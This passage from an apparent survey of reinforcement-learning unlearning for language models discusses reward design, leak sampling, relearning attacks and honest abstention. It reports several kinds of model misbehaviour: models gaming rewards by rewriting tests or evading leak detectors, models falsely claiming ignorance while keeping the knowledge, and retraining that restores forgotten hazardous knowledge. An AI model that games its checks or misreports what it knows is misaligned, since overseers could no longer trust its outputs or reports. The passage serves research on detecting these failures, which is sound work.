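| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge reduced the problem considerably but did not eliminate it. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only part of a requirement, or one that covered the right topic without making the required claim. An unlearning reward based on whether an answer is "about the broader topic" is vulnerable to the second mistake.

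A stronger judge helped less with what the rubric omitted. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

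The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to verified correctness or to things it should avoid. Longer answers met more of the criteria but also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they ran each setting only once. Overall quality in medicine fell less under the stronger judge, by 0.95 points compared with 2.26 under the weaker one.

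A disclosure penalty has the opposite imbalance, because it rewards an answer only for what it leaves out. Adding a usefulness term corrects this but can introduce the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. R2, for instance, has no criterion for truth, so even a more accurate judge would have had no basis for penalising the errors in the Bruce Lee answer.

### Weighted sums and gates

How a reward combines its terms determines whether success on one can compensate for failure on another. Suppose a rubric for a forget question gives a weight of 2 to revealing nothing about the target, and a weight of 1 to each of addressing the question directly, explaining the background and giving examples. A gated version multiplies the same total by 0 if the detector finds a leak and by 1 otherwise.

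| Answer | Weighted sum, no-leak weight 2 | Weighted sum, no-leak weight 4 | Gated, no-leak weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful general answer that does not address the question directly | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Detailed leak | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Vague leak that meets one other criterion | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Detailed leak that the detector misses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

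In the first version, a detailed leak gains more from the other criteria than it loses on the no-leak criterion. In a group of four refusals and four detailed leaks, each leak would get an advantage of +1 and each refusal −1. Raising the no-leak weight to 4 reverses this, because the other criteria have a combined weight of 3. However, if someone later added two more criteria of weight 1 each, the detailed leak would again score higher than the refusal. A gate does not need to be reweighted when criteria are added.

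Even with the higher weight, the sum still ranks some leaks above others. If a group contains seven vague leaks and one detailed leak, the detailed one gets an advantage of +2.65. The gate gives all eight a reward of 0, so it provides no signal, as often happened with R2 from a cold start.

Gates also make false alarms more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags the useful general answer, that answer's reward falls to 0.40 under the first weighted sum and to 0 under the gate. Gating makes no difference to leaks that the detector misses. A missed detailed leak gets a reward of 1 in all three versions, more than the useful general answer.

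Wu and Tang proposed both an additive and a multiplicative penalty for their test-rewriting models. From the model's internal activations they computed a score $z$ for how strongly an answer resembled a shortcut compared with the rest of its group. Answers with below-average scores got no bonus, so that the model would not learn to lower the score for its own sake. For $z>0$, the two versions change a reward $r$ to

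$$r-\alpha z\qquad\text{or}\qquad r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

with $\alpha=2$. If $\sigma$ is the usual sigmoid function, then for $z=1$ the additive version lowers a successful hack's total reward from 3.5 to 1.5. That is still more than the 0.5 for a program that compiles but fails the tests. The multiplicative version lowers it to −1.6, but it would do the same to a correct solution with the same score. Gupta and Joshi report that the method reduced Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its share of solved problems from 1.2% to 12.0%.

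### Amplifying existing habits

A reward can change a model's behaviour even if it contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, assigning rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding any response that contained a boxed answer raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

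Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of answers contained code. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Because the clipping limit is relative, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one update, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced consistent gains. This mechanism is separate from the effect of the softmax gradient, which already favours common answers when rewards are informative but tied.

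Later work disputes this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that had leaked into the model's training data. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal, and report similar gains for Llama and QwQ models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains from spurious rewards for a Llama model on only two tasks. Llama almost never wrote code on either task, so a habit of writing code cannot fully explain the gains.

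The size of these gains therefore depends on the model and on the mathematics benchmark. In unlearning too, a change after GRPO may not come from the content of the reward. Training on forget questions with random rewards would show how much refusal or leakage changes without any useful signal. This control should cover several model families. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and Balbastre and colleagues used one in all their runs.

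To block the habit they had identified, Shao and colleagues also used a gate that rewarded an answer only if it met the original condition and did not contain the string "python". With this gate, rewarding boxed answers no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding matches to a wrong answer still improved its MATH-500 score by as much as before, though gains on harder tests shrank. Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened other helpful habits, such as repeating less text. In unlearning, the habit that replaces a blocked one may instead be harmful, as when R1's term against refusals led the warm-started 1.5B models to leak more.

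## Whether the knowledge is still there after the reward is satisfied

Even if a reward had no loopholes and gave full marks only to true, useful answers that omit the target knowledge, a model could earn full marks with the knowledge intact. The model's parameters affect its average reward only through the probabilities of its answers. Suppose one model has lost the fact that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, while another still has it but has learned to talk about haunted-hotel stories instead. If both give the same answers equally often, any reward gives them the same average score. Adding terms for usefulness, truth or refusal therefore cannot distinguish them, and neither can the KL penalty, which also compares only answer probabilities.

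The two models may still differ on other questions, over many samples, or after someone retrains them. Researchers have rarely tested for these differences in models unlearned with reinforcement learning. RULE's main results all come from the model's answers, and Pang and colleagues describe the method as learning to refuse "rather than directly forgetting". HFRU went further with vision-language models by testing recognition with yes-or-no questions, and some models that no longer named a person still seemed to recognise him.

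For PURGE, Zaradoukas and colleagues report a membership inference score, which rises as texts about the target become harder for the model to predict. They present the result as effective unlearning, but PURGE raised the score only from 40.04 to 40.26, while negative preference optimisation (NPO) raised it to 44.75. The model therefore still predicted those texts almost as well as before. The score is also an imperfect test of removal, because a method that only adds instructions to the prompt, leaving the parameters unchanged, raised it to 43.59.

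No one seems to have published an experiment that retrains a PURGE or RULE model to see whether the knowledge returns, so most of the evidence below comes from other unlearning methods.

### Sampling the same question many times

Benchmarks usually take one answer per question, often at temperature 0, as Balbastre and colleagues did in their audit. Deployed chatbots sample their answers, and a user can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the most revealing of $k$ answers:

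$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

Here $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the $j$-th answer reveals. If each answer either leaks or does not, and leaks independently with probability $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 2%, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

Reisizadeh and colleagues estimated the measure by drawing 200 answers to each question and averaging the highest score over all possible subsets of $k$ answers. Another model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table gives results in percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors.

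| Model | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues' method | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

A high leak@128 does not prove that a model kept the knowledge unless it is clearly above the figure for a retrained model. The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts, presumably by guessing. NPO scored 12 percentage points higher, and BLUR-NPO scored lower. These results complicate Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. Someone who wants to stop disclosure may still care about lucky guesses, especially if users cannot tell them from real knowledge.

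The leaks were also spread unevenly across questions. If NPO had leaked on every question with the same 20.6% probability, eight samples would have produced at least one leak 84% of the time, instead of the observed 48%. NPO must have leaked often on some questions and hardly at all on others, so an average leak rate is not enough to predict leak@$k$.

None of the tested models used reinforcement learning. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method (also called RULE, but unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' RULE) repeatedly samples answers from the current model and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. On-policy reinforcement learning also trains on sampled leaks, so it may do better on this test than methods that use only fixed texts.

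Leaks become harder to train against as they become rarer. To keep the chance of a leak in 100 samples below 5%, the rate per answer has to be about 0.05% or less. At that rate, only about one in 240 groups of eight answers contains a leak for the reward to penalise.

### Retraining the model

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief retraining brings the knowledge back. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, forget 100 successive batches of scientific abstracts and computer code. They then fine-tuned it on the forgotten texts. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Each cell in the table gives the value after unlearning, then after retraining.

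| Learning rate in unlearning | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133 → 105 |

The last column measures how far the model's internal activations moved from those of the original model, along their two main directions of variation and averaged over the layers. At the two lower learning rates, accuracy collapsed but the activations moved relatively little, and retraining restored almost everything. At the highest rate, the damage was permanent, but the model had lost everything else too. The size of the shift predicted whether retraining would work, whereas accuracy before retraining was very low at every rate and close to zero at the highest. When the model had to forget only one batch, its activations kept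 almost the same structure in every layer.

Retraining on the forgotten texts also teaches them again, so the recovery in forget accuracy is only partial evidence that the knowledge survived. The retain scores are stronger evidence, because accuracy on the retain texts rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though retraining did not include them. Xu and colleagues also found that retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

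The main experiments never showed lasting forgetting that left other knowledge intact. The closest result came from a method that updates only the most influential parameters. It lowered forget accuracy to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised that only to 31.5%. But retain accuracy fell by 14 points, and this experiment did not include the harder test of retraining on the forgotten texts themselves.

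*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) offers better evidence that forgetting can survive retraining. Its method, JensUn, made a model forget facts on five topics. The researchers retrained the model on two of the topics and tested it on the other three, so correct answers could not come from the retraining data. Accuracy on those three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In another test, they retrained the model on up to 10 of 20 forgotten questions, and it recovered at most one of the remaining answers.

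Neither study tested models unlearned with reinforcement learning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) may explain the difference between methods. It found that existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's activations, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes to the minor directions lasted longer. If small changes are the easiest to reverse, as Xu and colleagues' results suggest, on-policy reinforcement learning could leave the forgotten knowledge easy to restore, because it tends to keep the model close to the original.

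A reward could depend on the model's activations as well as its answers, but it is hard to know what to measure. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that methods which edit activations typically assume the sensitive information sits in a few identifiable places, and do not guarantee that they remove all of it. A model might also learn to evade the measurement, as it might any other detector.

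### Refusals and claims of ignorance

If the model still has the knowledge, "I don't know" is false, but "I can't discuss that" may be true either way because it isn't a claim about what the model knows. RULE's refusal patterns reward both kinds of reply. Zhang and colleagues describe their model's behaviour as "honest abstention" and cite a rise in its TruthfulQA score from 36.4 to 50.5. But TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the result does not show whether the model had lost its knowledge of the target.

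Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tried to separate real ignorance from pretence. They tested nine methods, none of which used reinforcement learning, on questions about hazardous biology. Five were variants of gradient ascent or NPO, three scrambled the model's internal activations for the material to be forgotten, and one trained the model to say "I don't know". They count a model as honest about the forget set only if it has forgotten the material and consistently admits its ignorance. Inventing a substitute answer counts as dishonest, and so does a refusal that hides retained knowledge.

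The model trained to say "I don't know" failed this standard. It often refused open questions but still answered many multiple-choice questions on the same material correctly. RMU, one of the methods that scramble activations, brought multiple-choice accuracy close to chance, but the resulting model refused only 1.4% of open questions.

Gu and colleagues also offered "I don't know" as a fifth option in the multiple-choice test. Models trained with gradient ascent chose it very often, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". Shuffling the options showed that the models had been favouring the last position rather than admitting ignorance. After the shuffle, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, both close to the 20% expected by chance.

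In a further test, Gu and colleagues asked each refused question again. A model treated with RMU and then trained to say "I don't know" refused 63.4% of questions the first time, but only 26.2% both times. Their own method, ReVa, instead moves the activations for forgotten questions towards those that accompany a refusal. With ReVa added to RMU, the model refused 60.9% the first time and 45.4% both times.

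Gu and colleagues treat stable refusal as necessary but not sufficient for honesty. A model that always hid the knowledge would pass the repeated-question test. The multiple-choice test can expose some hidden knowledge, but it too relies on the answers the model gives. Their refusal rate also combines statements of uncertainty with plain refusals, although only statements of uncertainty can be false claims of ignorance.

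In deployment, it would be safer for the model to say that it will not discuss Stephen King than to say "I'm not familiar with Stephen King." If a developer does want the model to claim ignorance, forgetting and refusal need to be checked separately. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) separates the two when training models that handle images and text, using one objective to suppress the answer, another to teach the model when to refuse, and a third to preserve its other abilities.

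### Damage outside the tested questions

Unlearning can also unintentionally remove or block other knowledge. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested four unlearning methods based on gradient ascent, NPO or scrambled activations. They used reinforcement learning only in the search, to train a separate model to write questions that the unlearned model answered badly.

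The first set of questions used keywords from the harmful texts in harmless contexts. A judge rated the answers from 1 to 10, and between 31.7% and 75.2% received a 1, depending on the method. Before unlearning, none did. On the questions found by the search, the share was 82.3% to 98.7%, but the search kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers, so this range does not estimate how often ordinary users would see such failures. The first range is more informative because the researchers wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned models' answers.

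This damage mostly did not show up on standard benchmarks. The RMU model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, yet the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences.

The attempted repairs also provided evidence of suppression. After one method had reduced the share of harmful answers on the forget set to zero, Ko and colleagues trained the model to match the original model's answers, using only harmless questions that the unlearned model had failed. The harmful share rose to 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions raised it to 10%. When they instead added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, the harmful share stayed at zero, but a new search after each of three rounds found questions with failure rates of 87% to 95%.

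PURGE caused only small losses of neighbouring knowledge in its first experiment, which suggests that reinforcement learning may do less of this damage. But RWKU's neighbour questions are fixed, and a search adapted to the model could find failures that they miss. Applying Ko and colleagues' search to a model trained with R2 would show whether the model also answers in general terms about other subjects.

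### When non-disclosure is enough

If users can reach a chatbot only through a company's website, the developer may only need the model to withhold the knowledge reliably. Users cannot retrain the model, and the company controls how it samples answers. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the most likely tokens, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as the number of samples grew. The company can also limit repeated requests and check answers before showing them. If its aim is to stop the chatbot from reciting a book, for example, knowledge that never reaches a user may do little harm.

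Some researchers, including Pang and colleagues, already count as unlearning methods that leave the parameters unchanged and steer the output through prompts or classifiers. For a hosted chatbot, these methods are therefore an important comparison for reinforcement learning. A filter can block a leak without changing how the model answers questions about anyone else, although, like a reward, it may miss reworded leaks.

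The case for accepting silence is weaker when the developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone who downloads them can remove an external filter, choose other sampling settings or retrain the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most approximate methods left recoverable information in the intermediate layers, and warns about people sharing and reusing such models as if they were safe. For hazardous knowledge, a single recovery could defeat the purpose of unlearning. For personal data, it is unclear whether silence is enough, because the scope of the right to deletion is unsettled.
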